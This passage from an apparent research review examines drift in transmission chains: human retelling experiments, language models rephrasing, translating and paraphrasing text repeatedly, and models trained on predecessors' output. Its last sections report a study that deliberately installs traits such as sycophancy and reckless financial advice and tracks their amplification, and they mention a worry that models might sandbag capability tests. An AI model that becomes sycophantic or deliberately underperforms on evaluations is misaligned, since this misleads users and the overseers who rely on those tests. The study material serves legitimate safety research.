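In most of these chains, improvements had to come from people of roughly similar ability. *Hybrid social learning in human-Algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) examines what happens when one member is an algorithm with better solutions than the human players, using a large behavioural study and a simulation of many individual players. Of all the human experiments, it is the closest to a chain with a stronger teacher.

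The people who came immediately after the algorithm performed better, but the gain was quickly lost further down the chain. The paper suggests that human bias may have kept people from preserving the algorithm's solutions, which would fit what happened to complex sorting methods when people could not choose their teachers. Performance was measurable in these chains too, so having a score does not guarantee that a better solution will last.

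The result makes sense if the algorithm acted like a new seed, changing what the chain passed on at one point without changing the later learners. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each person keeps the better solution with probability 0.6 and nobody rediscovers it. The first person after the algorithm has it 60 per cent of the time and the fifth only 8 per cent. If the algorithm returned at every fourth position, the three people in between would have the solution 39 per cent of the time on average, however long the chain ran.

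Christiano's loop is closer to the second arrangement, because amplification happens in every round. The experiment is therefore better for predicting what happens if amplification stops or can no longer find the solution that the last model lost, and is a poor guide to how fast the loop would lose a gain. A skill that successors tend to drop has to be supplied repeatedly, not just by one excellent teacher early in the chain.

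A lasting record can also help people repeatedly. Caldwell and Millen kept every plane and tower on display, so people could still copy a good design after a few others had ignored it. Access to the original documents sharply reduced distortion in the chains on nuclear energy and food additives. Neither experiment shows how much the record contributed to lasting improvement, because the planes and towers were always on display and the documents were available at only one position.

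### Qualities that nobody scored

All the chains that improved got feedback from something outside the chain, such as a tape measure, a sloping track or a machine that lit up. Choosing among teachers and displaying old work both used this feedback by helping people find and copy what had already done well. The feedback protected only what it measured. The tape measure showed how far a plane flew, but nothing in the task rewarded a chain for keeping several different designs, and the designs became more alike. In the wheel experiment, students could earn money for speed but not for understanding, and only speed improved.

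Understanding did not get worse in that experiment, so a quality doesn't always decline when it isn't scored. It may survive because people find it natural, or because the measured result depends on it, as with the distinctions people needed in the artificial languages. A quality is most at risk when it makes the score slightly worse.

A careful person in the sorting task might go along the finished row once more to make sure that it is in order. This takes five more comparisons and usually changes nothing, so she earns less than someone who skips it, and learners who choose their teachers by results will tend not to choose her. Suppose half the population are careful, and a careful person attracts 80 per cent as many pupils as a careless one. Even if everyone copies their teacher perfectly and no one is biased against checking, only about 6 per cent would still check the row after 12 generations.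 Choosing teachers by results, which preserved the complex algorithms, would therefore also remove most of the checking.

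## Language models passing text to one another

In a chain of language models, each model receives a text and an instruction, such as to rephrase it, and its output becomes the next model's input. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so these chains test what happens to text that models process repeatedly, not the effects of training. If the same model is used at every step, only the text can drift.

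Such chains resemble amplification, in which copies of one model pass text to each other, more than distillation, which produces a new model. Much of the loss in human chains comes from people having to retell a story from memory. A model has the whole text available while it writes, so if the text still drifts, forgetting can't be the cause.

Nearly all of these chains used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have superseded. The results are therefore better evidence of what kinds of drift can occur than of how much drift to expect from a current model.

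### Material borrowed from human experiments

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran five preregistered experiments in which they gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier studies with people. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues report that these chains showed biases for gender stereotypes and for social, threatening, negative and biology-related information. People had favoured much the same kinds of content when they passed on stories and rumours.

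A model trained on human writing could acquire these preferences because the writing already reflects them. Its training data could also have included the test material or reports of the human results. Neither explanation requires the model to process a story as a person does, so the similarity between models and people may not extend to other material. Perez and colleagues also cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which language models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information.

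Running people and models on the same tasks would allow a more direct comparison. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes online platforms that let researchers run human chains on a much larger scale than before, which should make this easier.

### Fifty generations of rewriting

Perez and colleagues chose 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, rather than reusing material from human studies. They selected the texts to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and is based on ratings of individual words. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

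Each chain started with one text and ran for 50 generations, with the same model and instruction at every step. The experiment used six models and three instructions: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Each combination of text, model and instruction was repeated five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

One seed was an angry message to a supposed friend who had falsely accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 generations of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was a calm note that ended the friendship for much the same reasons, without the insults. When the task was to take inspiration from the message, the chain ended as advice on forming authentic relationships, and when the task was to continue it, the chain ended as a tribute to a dead friend.

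Perez and colleagues compared the texts from the first generation with those from each later one. In most cases the later texts became steadily easier to tell apart from the first, especially under the two freer instructions. A test of single outputs would therefore have missed much of the change.

### A line that locates the attractor

To estimate where each kind of chain was heading, Perez and colleagues compared every final text with its seed. For each model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line:

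final value = I + s × initial value

The slope, s, is the share of the difference between two seeds that remains after 50 generations. If s is 1, the whole difference remains, and if s is 0, the seed no longer matters. The intercept, I, is the final value that the line predicts for a seed with a value of zero.

The attractor is the value that the line leaves unchanged. Solving x = I + s × x gives x = I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s, the share of the distance to the attractor that a text covers in 50 generations.

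In an invented example, the line for positivity has I = 0.42 and s = 0.3. The attractor is at 0.42/(1 − 0.3) = 0.6, and its strength is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A seed text with a positivity of −0.8 starts 1.4 below the attractor. After 50 generations, 30 per cent of that gap remains, or 0.42, so the text's positivity is 0.18. If the same line applies to each later block of 50 generations, the values are as follows.

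| Positivity of the seed | After 50 generations | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Both seeds approach 0.6 from opposite sides. Perez and colleagues checked the method by estimating attractors from the first ten generations and comparing them with the texts after 50 generations. They judged the agreement good, though only by eye.

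The slope covers all 50 generations at once, so it gives little information about how quickly a chain loses the influence of its seed. The slope would be near zero whether that took three generations or 45.

A single line also hides splits between chains. For both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, positivity scores clustered around two values. If half the chains ended at 0.9 and half at −0.5, whatever their seeds, the line would be flat and would put an attractor of maximum strength at 0.2, where there are no texts. Llama3-8B had a lower estimated attractor for positivity than four of the other models, but this may mean that more of its chains ended up negative, not that its typical text was less cheerful.

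### What strengthens or moves an attractor

Freer instructions led to stronger attraction. On the scale from 0 to 1, attraction was between 0.22 and 0.42 stronger (a 95 per cent credible interval) when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and taking inspiration from the text fell in between. The design partly explains this difference, because each model passed on only its new text, and a continuation need not repeat anything from the original. A further experiment with Llama3-8B avoided this problem by varying only how much change the instruction allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again strengthened attraction for every property except length.

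Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and it fell to almost zero within a few generations. Length had weaker attractors, and the direction of change varied. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Drift can therefore be consistent for one model but differ in direction between models.

Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral. They were probably the two most capable models in the experiment, so newer models might drift less. But six models are too few to establish a trend.

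The ranking of two models can also reverse as a chain gets longer. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one generation, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine. An invented example shows how this can happen. In each generation, one model moves the toxicity score halfway to an attractor at 0.2, and another moves it a fifth of the way to an attractor at zero. If the seed text scores 0.8, their first outputs score 0.50 and 0.64, and their ninth outputs score 0.20 and 0.11. The first score depends mainly on how fast a model moves the text, and later scores depend increasingly on the model's attractor.

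Perez and colleagues compared Mixtral and Llama3-70B before and after fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and found that it also moved some attractors. The fine-tuned versions had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts, and were drawn more strongly towards low toxicity. A developer who measured drift in one version of a model would therefore need to measure it again after further training.

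The mixture of models in a chain also affects its attractor. In chains that alternated between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, the attractor often lay between those of the two models, but not always. Navarro and colleagues similarly found that in simulated chains of learners with different priors, the end point was not simply the average.

### Translation chains that lose the facts

None of the four properties measures whether a text is still true to its source. To study this, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In a chain that went through Thai, the tenth version reported that a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth the bus had received $50,000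 in compensation. In the hundredth, the compensation, still 50,000, went to a small car.

Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy by splitting each version into claims and having another model check each one against the original. This score falls when a chain adds or alters claims, but not necessarily when it drops them, since a text reduced to one claim from the original could still score 100 per cent. In the most complicated chains, each round went through four other languages, and after ten rounds the original supported only about 5 per cent of the claims. People who retold stories also lost most of the details, but these models had largely replaced the original details with different ones.

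The intermediate language made a large difference to how fast accuracy fell. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral-7B more than five times as fast. Chains through German and Dutch also did well. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that distortion is lower when a language resembles English and is common in the training data, but the two tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, yet Mistral lost accuracy through it about as fast as through Chinese, so a shared alphabet is not enough to keep distortion low.

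Chains with more languages lost accuracy faster per round, but this may be only because each of their rounds included more translations. A round through four languages requires five translations, and a round through two requires three, so after ten rounds the first chain has been through 50 translations and the second through 30.

Lowering the temperature and giving stricter instructions both reduced the distortion. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable word. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. In tests on 30 news articles translated into French and back, accuracy at a temperature near zero dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Accuracy also held up better when the prompt included an explicit instruction not to add, omit or change any details.

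Mohamed and colleagues conclude that some distortion is unavoidable, but the result at low temperature suggests that it need not keep accumulating. Once a translation and its back-translation reproduce each other, nothing more changes. The stable version may still contain any earlier errors, much as the people in Sperber's thought experiment would faithfully pass on a star even if the original drawing had been something else. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, which is small even for 2024, so larger ones may well translate more accurately.

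### Paraphrases that return to earlier wording

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier, even though most sentences can be reworded in many ways, which should in principle allow endless variety. GPT-4o-mini, for example, kept switching between calling a Senate filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection".

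The model has to change the wording but sees only the latest version. If "protection" is the most probable replacement for "safeguard", and "safeguard" for "protection", the text will go back and forth. A variation of the experiment supports this explanation. When the model also saw the version before last and had to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds.

These cycles are only approximate. Wang and colleagues found that versions two rounds apart differed by an average of 19 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for Llama3-70B, measured as the share of the text that one would have to edit to turn one version into the other. But the pattern persisted when they changed the prompt, raised the temperature or alternated between four models.

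The method encouraged repetition because in each round the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycles. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. When the model always used the most probable next word, the chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle, such as alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". The chains kept producing new sentences when words were picked at random, in proportion to their probability.

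Geng and colleagues extended some of the random chains to 500 steps, using GPT-4o-mini and 150 seed sentences of each type.

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentences in the first 50 steps, on average | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Different sentences in all 500 steps, on average | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps | 67% | 66% | 76% |

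Each chain returned often to a small core of about ten sentences but had not settled. Geng and colleagues estimated a stationary distribution from the first half of each chain and used it to predict how often the core sentences would appear in the second half. The prediction was worse than assuming that the frequencies from the first half would continue. If a single sentence needs more than 500 steps to reach its long-run behaviour, that behaviour may matter little in practice. They also alternated GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much newer model, and some sentences still recurred. This small check gives some reason to think that the effect is not confined to older models.

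Returning to earlier wording is often harmless, and new wording can hide a change in meaning. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the successive versions of a sentence about music's ability to unite people. By the eighteenth rewriting, the sentence had become a claim that music had united people for centuries, although each version looked like a reasonable paraphrase of the one before.

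Convergence also depends on the instruction. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that repeatedly paraphrasing a text may make meanings converge, while repeatedly negating it may make them diverge. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites a study by Peitek and colleagues in which models that repeatedly revised computer code also showed patterns of convergence.

### Using a chain to find a model's prior

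The convergence theorem says that a chain of sampling learners ends at their prior, and psychologists have used this result to measure what people expect. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4, which they identify in a later version of the paper as GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024.

In their simplest example, Zhu and Griffiths ask the model to predict the lifespan of a man aged 20, and it answers 65. A computer then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and they ask the model about a man of that age. After enough rounds, the frequency of each answer should match its probability under the model's prior. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds for each topic.

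Zhu and Griffiths also asked the model to estimate how strongly a protein activates a gene. The model saw how many of 16 DNA fragments had responded with the protein and how many of another 16 had responded without it. It then estimated the strength of the protein and of any background cause, and the researchers used these estimates to generate the next set of numbers. The resulting prior looked much like one that psychologists had found in people, who expect the protein to be a strong cause. However, the human data were available only as published graphs, so they compared the two by eye.

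A better test of a prior is whether it predicts new answers. Zhu and Griffiths collected more judgments about proteins from the same model and compared how well they were predicted by the prior from the chains and by a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that activate a gene, the prior from the chains had a slightly smaller typical error (0.19 compared with 0.21). For proteins that suppress one, its error was slightly larger (0.27 compared with 0.26), although its predictions correlated better with the model's answers. The chains had therefore recovered some information about the model, but it added little to what a flat prior could predict.

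In the coin experiment, GPT-4 received the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. This prediction set the odds for the next ten flips. Most chains moved towards all heads or all tails, as they would if the model's prior favoured completely biased coins. Zhu and Griffiths compare this with Reali and Griffiths's chains, in which people settled on one of two words for an object. But when Reali and Griffiths gave people coins, nine of their ten chains moved back towards an even split.

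### A false prior from fixed answers

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model that sees seven heads in ten always predicts 70 in 100, without choosing among hypotheses or preferring biased coins. The next ten flips are still random, so the count drifts to zero or ten and stays there, as in the word-order chains of unbiased maximisers. The procedure causes the chain to end at the extremes, but an experimenter who assumes that the model samples would infer what Cui and Yu call a "false prior".

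Such chains keep a trace of their seed, unlike long chains of samplers, so one way to tell them apart is to start chains from different values and see whether they end in the same place. Cui and Yu tried this with six models, all at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the starting value matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
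| Gemma-2-2B | Like GPT-4o, but avoiding all heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spread around half heads | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the model with fixed answers even though it chose its words partly at random, so random wording evidently does not make a model's judgments random.

The test can rule out sampling but can't confirm it. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could escape from all tails but not from all heads. This small quirk was enough to make every chain end at all heads, whatever its starting value, even though the result looks like a strong prior. Cui and Yu accept that the outcome reflects the repeated prompting and not a belief that coins always land heads.

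Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 Turbo, so the objection does not prove that Zhu and Griffiths misread their chains. Splitting the original chains by starting value would help test the objection. Some began at 30 per cent heads and others at 70, and if the answers were fixed, the average share of heads in each group should have stayed at its starting value.

The lifespan chains are stronger evidence of prior knowledge. A model that simply picked the lifespan most likely to produce the age it saw would predict that every man dies at his current age. None of the models answered like this, and each model's chains ended in much the same distribution from every starting value, so the models must have used some knowledge of how long people live. Even so, the distribution may not be their prior. Suppose a model's prior realistically reflects how much lifespans vary, but the model always answers with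 a typical figure, such as 80 for any man under 70. Its chains would cluster around 80 from any starting value, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that its prior puts almost everyone's death at about that age.

### Fixed points and priors

Perez and colleagues define an attractor as a fixed point of the repeated process, whereas Zhu and Griffiths look for a prior. Perez and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition assumes nothing about how the model reasons, because models may not have priors in the sense that people do. But a fixed point describes one property under one instruction, so a new instruction requires new chains. A prior, if someone could recover it reliably, would also apply to different amounts of data and would give the probability of rare outcomes. A developer may care more about the one chain in a hundred that ends in a dangerous answer than about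 the average of the rest.

Anyone who relied on either approach alone would misinterpret GPT-4o-mini's coin chains. Because the answers follow the data so closely, the average final share of heads equals the starting share. The fitted line would have an intercept of zero and a slope of 1, so the attractor strength would be zero, even though every chain eventually ends at an extreme. Someone who took the final values as the model's prior would wrongly conclude that it strongly favors trick coins. Plotting all the final values separately for each starting value would avoid both mistakes.

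Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Evolution*, also use the Bayesian approach to explain how chains of language models can magnify slight biases. They pay particular attention to how an interaction phase, between one generation's imitation and the next, can change what gets passed on. The filter that removed ambiguous words in the alien-language experiment had a similar role.

The theorem gives an idea of what such a phase can achieve. Suppose models summarise safety reports, with a prior probability of 0.7 for leaving a risk out, 0.2 for mentioning it vaguely and 0.1 for describing it precisely. Without a filter, a long chain of samplers would leave the risk out 70 per cent of the time. If a checker rejects every summary that omits the risk and makes the model try again, the chain can move only between the other two options, and it ends at their prior probabilities, rescaled to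 add up to one. Every summary then mentions the risk, but two-thirds do so vaguely, because the checker tests only for omission and the models' prior still makes vague mentions twice as likely as precise ones.

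## Models trained on their predecessors' output

In some experiments, each model trains on text that its predecessor wrote, so the models can drift as well as the text, whereas rewriting chains leave the models unchanged. These training chains are the closest to repeated distillation, although the teacher is just the previous model, with no extra computation to improve its answers.

A new generation can begin from either of two starting points. In a restarted chain, every model begins as a copy of the same initial model, M[0], and trains on the data D[n] that its predecessor produced:

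M[n] = Train(M[0], D[n])

In a continual chain, each model begins with its predecessor's weights:

M[n] = Train(M[n−1], D[n])

A restarted chain resembles the human experiments, where each generation is a new person and only the material passes between them. A continual chain is more like one person repeatedly studying her own earlier work. Suppose a round of training can raise a model's cheerfulness by at most five points out of 100. After ten rounds, a restarted chain can be at most five points above M[0], but a continual chain can be 50 points above.

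### Replacing old data or adding to it

Much of the early research concerned model collapse, in which models trained on generated text gradually lose quality and variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). Vanmassenhove's *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) summarises their work as showing that improbable events disappear first. Similarly, in her own earlier experiments with machine translation, the French word "présidentes", for female presidents, vanished from the output. Chance alone can cause such losses. If a rare word happens not to occur in one generation's data, the next model can't learn it from that data.

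Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the original data rather than replacing the original. Schaeffer, who co-wrote that paper, objects in *Comments on Shumailov et al* that collapse appears when researchers deliberately induce it under conditions that don't match practice.

How much accumulation helps depends on the kind of drift. Suppose each model only estimates an average from its data and generates a new batch of numbers around that estimate. The first batch is real, and all batches are the same size. If each batch replaces the last, every new error carries over in full. If all the batches stay in the pool, the tenth is a tenth of the data, so it moves the estimate by only a tenth of its error. The table compares random errors with a small shift that every model adds to its output in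 the same direction.

| Batches so far | Random error, old data replaced | Random error, old data kept | Directed shift, old data replaced | Directed shift, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 99 | 4.2 |

The random errors are given as typical sizes, in multiples of the error from one batch, and the directed shifts are in multiples of the shift one model adds. Keeping the old data bounds random drift but only slows directed drift, which still grows without limit.

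Even a little real data may prevent total collapse. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* describes a study, published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, in which a single real data point always prevented collapse. The study used statistical models much simpler than chatbots. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, collapse has not happened to any AI system in use. But a model could still lose most of its rarer knowledge without collapsing completely.

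### Ten generations of ordinary text

In a September 2024 letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths linked collapse to human language chains. Several of them had worked on the human experiments and the convergence theorem. (Princeton University lists the letter as *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024).) Dongxin Guo and colleagues later tested the idea. Their paper credits the letter to Shumailov and colleagues, apparently by mistake, and says it explains collapse by the same trade-off between simplicity and usefulness that Kirby and colleagues found in human chains.

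Guo and colleagues ran restarted chains of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. Each chain started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those continuations. They ran every condition five times.

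One study tracked 50 sentence constructions, sorted into four groups by frequency. By the tenth generation of LLaMA-2, the rarest group had kept 32 per cent of its original diversity and the most common group 88 per cent. Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted throughout. Rhetorical questions faded after about three generations, and cleft sentences, such as "it was the dog that barked", after about four.

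Guo and colleagues attribute this order partly to frequency and partly to function. Clefts and rhetorical questions depend on context, which they argue language models handle less well than grammatical form. But both are also rare, and frequency accounts for about half of the variation in how long constructions lasted. Comparing equally rare constructions that differ in how much they depend on context would help separate the two explanations.

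The study's main test measured compositional structure, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar forms. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" express the same roles with the same grammatical pattern. A higher score means a closer match between form and meaning across many such pairs.

The researchers also tested two filters. One discarded a random 30 per cent of the passages. The other used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. This second filter kept the highest-scoring 70 per cent.

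| Generation | No filter | Random filter | Task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The result for the task-based filter held when Guo and colleagues replaced the judge with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family. This result fits the human finding that usefulness protects structure, though a judge that scores passages is a rough substitute for a listener. The judge in the main experiment was also larger than the models in the chain, so the filter may have worked partly by adding information those models lacked.

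The filter slowed the drift but did not stop it. The structure score was already falling by the tenth generation. The number of different words fell from 28,412 to 22,847 with the filter, compared with 14,209 without it. Irregular verb forms declined by 15 per cent with the filter and 43 per cent without it.

The early rise in the unfiltered chains matters to Guo and colleagues because ordinary collapse should produce only a decline. To test whether the first few generations were only removing irregularities from human text, they ran more chains from artificially regular text. In these, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. They take the rise in these chains as proof that removing irregularities was not the cause, but the five unfiltered runs that began with ordinary text ended between 0.29 and 0.33, so a rise of 0.02 is within the usual variation between runs. The similar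 final scores from both kinds of seed text are better evidence for an attractor.

### Drift from the sampling settings

Some of this drift may come mainly from how the text was sampled rather than from how the models learn. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes probable words more probable, and with nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely words once the others cover 95 per cent of the probability. Both settings favour common forms directly. Guo and colleagues regard a low temperature as a tight bottleneck, but a bottleneck in the convergence theorem passes on fewer examples without favouring any of them.

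Suppose a model uses a rare form 10 per cent of the time and a common alternative 90 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, the rare form makes up only 6 per cent of its output. If the next model learns that proportion perfectly, the same temperature reduces the rare form to 3 per cent. The common form then exceeds 95 per cent, so nucleus sampling with a threshold of 95 per cent removes the rare one within two generations, even though the learner copied without bias.

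Restarting from the initial model should slow this process, since each new copy begins with the original proportions. Still, the results fit the explanation. After ten generations, the structure score was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.37 at a temperature of 1. Chains at a temperature of 1 without nucleus sampling would show how much of the drift comes from the learners. Separating the learners' effect from that of sampling is useful because developers can change their sampling settings much more easily than a model's inductive bias.

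### A curve that bends the wrong way

Guo and colleagues also take a change in word frequencies as evidence that rare words were disappearing. In most texts, a word's frequency depends on its rank in a list from the most to the least common, roughly as

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

The Zipf exponent, α, fell from 1.07 to 0.82 in the unfiltered LLaMA-2 chains. The researchers interpret this as a narrowing of the vocabulary, but a lower exponent means that frequencies differ less between common and rare words. Their exponents and word counts imply that the 100 most common words would make up 57 per cent of the seed text but only 30 per cent of the text in generation ten. That share should have grown if common words had crowded out rare ones.

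The number of different words halved, so many words did disappear. This count is more direct evidence than the exponent, which does not independently support that conclusion.

Other details of the study also need checking. The paper gives a standardised effect size of 1.93 for the change in the exponent, which implies a typical spread between runs of about 0.12, yet the five runs ended within 0.04 of one another. An appendix describes chains with less data as having converged by generation 15, but the experiment ran for ten generations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five runs, their nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true value 81 to 83 per cent of the time.

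One example Guo and colleagues give from generation ten is "He goed to the store and bought groceries." This is surprising in a restarted chain, because every generation begins with a model already trained on many uses of "went". They have released their code, so other researchers can test these results, but the paper dates only from May 2026. The early loss of rare constructions is the most credible finding because it agrees with earlier work. The rise and fall in compositional structure should count as provisional until someone replicates it, preferably with newer models.

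### Seven installed traits

Developers who repeatedly distil an assistant also need to know what happens to its character. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied seven traits that they had deliberately installed in models. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, a mystical effusiveness that the researchers call "bliss", and misalignment, represented by reckless financial advice. When a user complained of feeling invisible, an example answer for bliss began, "You are seen—the Spiral sees all."

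Each chain started with a seed model, made by training an initial model on a small set of examples to give it the trait. The seed model then generated training data for the next generation, and so on. In the question-and-answer chains, the questions were ordinary requests for advice about work, health and personal problems. GPT-4o-mini measured the trait by scoring each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100.

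Roe and colleagues counted a chain as amplifying a trait if a model in the fourth generation or later scored at least 15 points above the seed model. This test is lenient because a single high score was enough, but a chain whose seed model scored above 85 could not pass it.

The researchers tried three kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce its predecessor's answers. In document training, it learns from free-form texts that its predecessor wrote from neutral openings, a small-scale imitation of learning from web pages. In preference training, it learns to favour one answer in a pair over the other. The main supervised and document experiments used restarted chains, and the researchers ran preference training both with and without restarts.

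| Training | Restarted chains | Continual chains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Traits mostly lasted or decayed, with a few unstable increases | Mixed results for hopelessness, much as in restarted chains |
| Documents | 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait | No clear amplification |
| Preferences | Little or no amplification in most runs | Reliable amplification for bliss and optimism, moderate for misanthropy, very slight for misalignment |

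The amount of data strongly affected the supervised chains. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 generations. With only a few dozen answers, a difference of two examples could change the outcome. Superstitious optimism increased in a chain that began with 24 seed examples but fell almost to zero by the sixth generation in a chain that began with 26.

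Roe and colleagues repeated some of the supervised experiments in which a trait had grown. When they kept the original seed model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in only one of 170.

The lower figure probably makes amplification look rarer than it is. In the hopelessness experiments, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from the researchers' 5 per cent threshold to their 40 per cent threshold. Many retrained seed models therefore never acquired the trait, so later generations had nothing to amplify. With the original seed models, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats. Some seed models apparently make amplification likely, though a developer would rarely produce one by accident.

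### Why preferences add up

Supervised training teaches each model to imitate its predecessor, so a perfect student would match it exactly. For preference training, Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answer came from the predecessor and the rejected one from the initial model, as though users always preferred the newest version. The new model learns to be more like its predecessor and less like the initial model, which can move it further from the initial model than its predecessor was.

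The method penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. In the restarted chains, the reference was always the initial model. In the continual chains, it was the predecessor, so the penalty never pulled a model back towards the initial one.

Restarting does not rule out amplification in principle. Let o[n] be the odds that generation n shows the trait in an answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty. If answers differ only in whether they show the trait, and training continues until it fits the preferences as well as possible, the method's loss function gives:

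Restarted: o[n] = o[0] × (o[n−1] / o[0])^(1/β)

Continual: o[n] = o[n−1] × (o[n−1] / o[0])^(1/β)

If the initial model shows the trait in 20 per cent of its answers, the seed model shows it in 25 per cent, and β is 0.4, the next two models in a restarted chain would show it in about 34 and 60 per cent. Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, so their restarted chains should have amplified the traits if training had gone this far.

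Most restarted chains did not amplify the trait, probably because each round was short. In the main experiments, each model trained once on 40 to 160 pairs, too few to reach the best fit. The exception is consistent with this, because it used a constant learning rate and a larger set of pairs. Its restarted chains did amplify a trait, though the increase stopped after the second generation. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. The calculation suggests that developers should also watch how much training they do in each round, because restarting may protect less when rounds are long.

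Carrying over the weights alone did not reliably cause amplification either. Continual document training produced no clear amplification, and continual supervised training produced about the same mix of results as restarting. The reliable increases came from combining inherited weights with a repeated preference for the newer model. All the preference experiments used one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so it is not yet known whether larger models behave the same way.

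The preference need not come from a bad motive. Roe and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps updating its model on feedback from users who like agreeable answers, which could make the model steadily more sycophantic. They also worry that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities if graders reward answers that seem cautious.

### Amplification and coherence

Amplification often damaged the answers. The supervised model with the highest scores for superstitious optimism wrote little except luck-related emojis. Hopeless models got stuck repeating apologies, and document-trained models wrote short, repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues regard this damage as a natural deterrent, since a developer would be unlikely to release a model with such damaged answers.

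The deterrent was weaker in preference training. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of these chains, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth generation. For a while, the models' wording became less predictable, so they were not repeating one stock answer. Coherence fell sharply in three of the chains for superstitious optimism, all with a weak penalty and relatively large sets of pairs.

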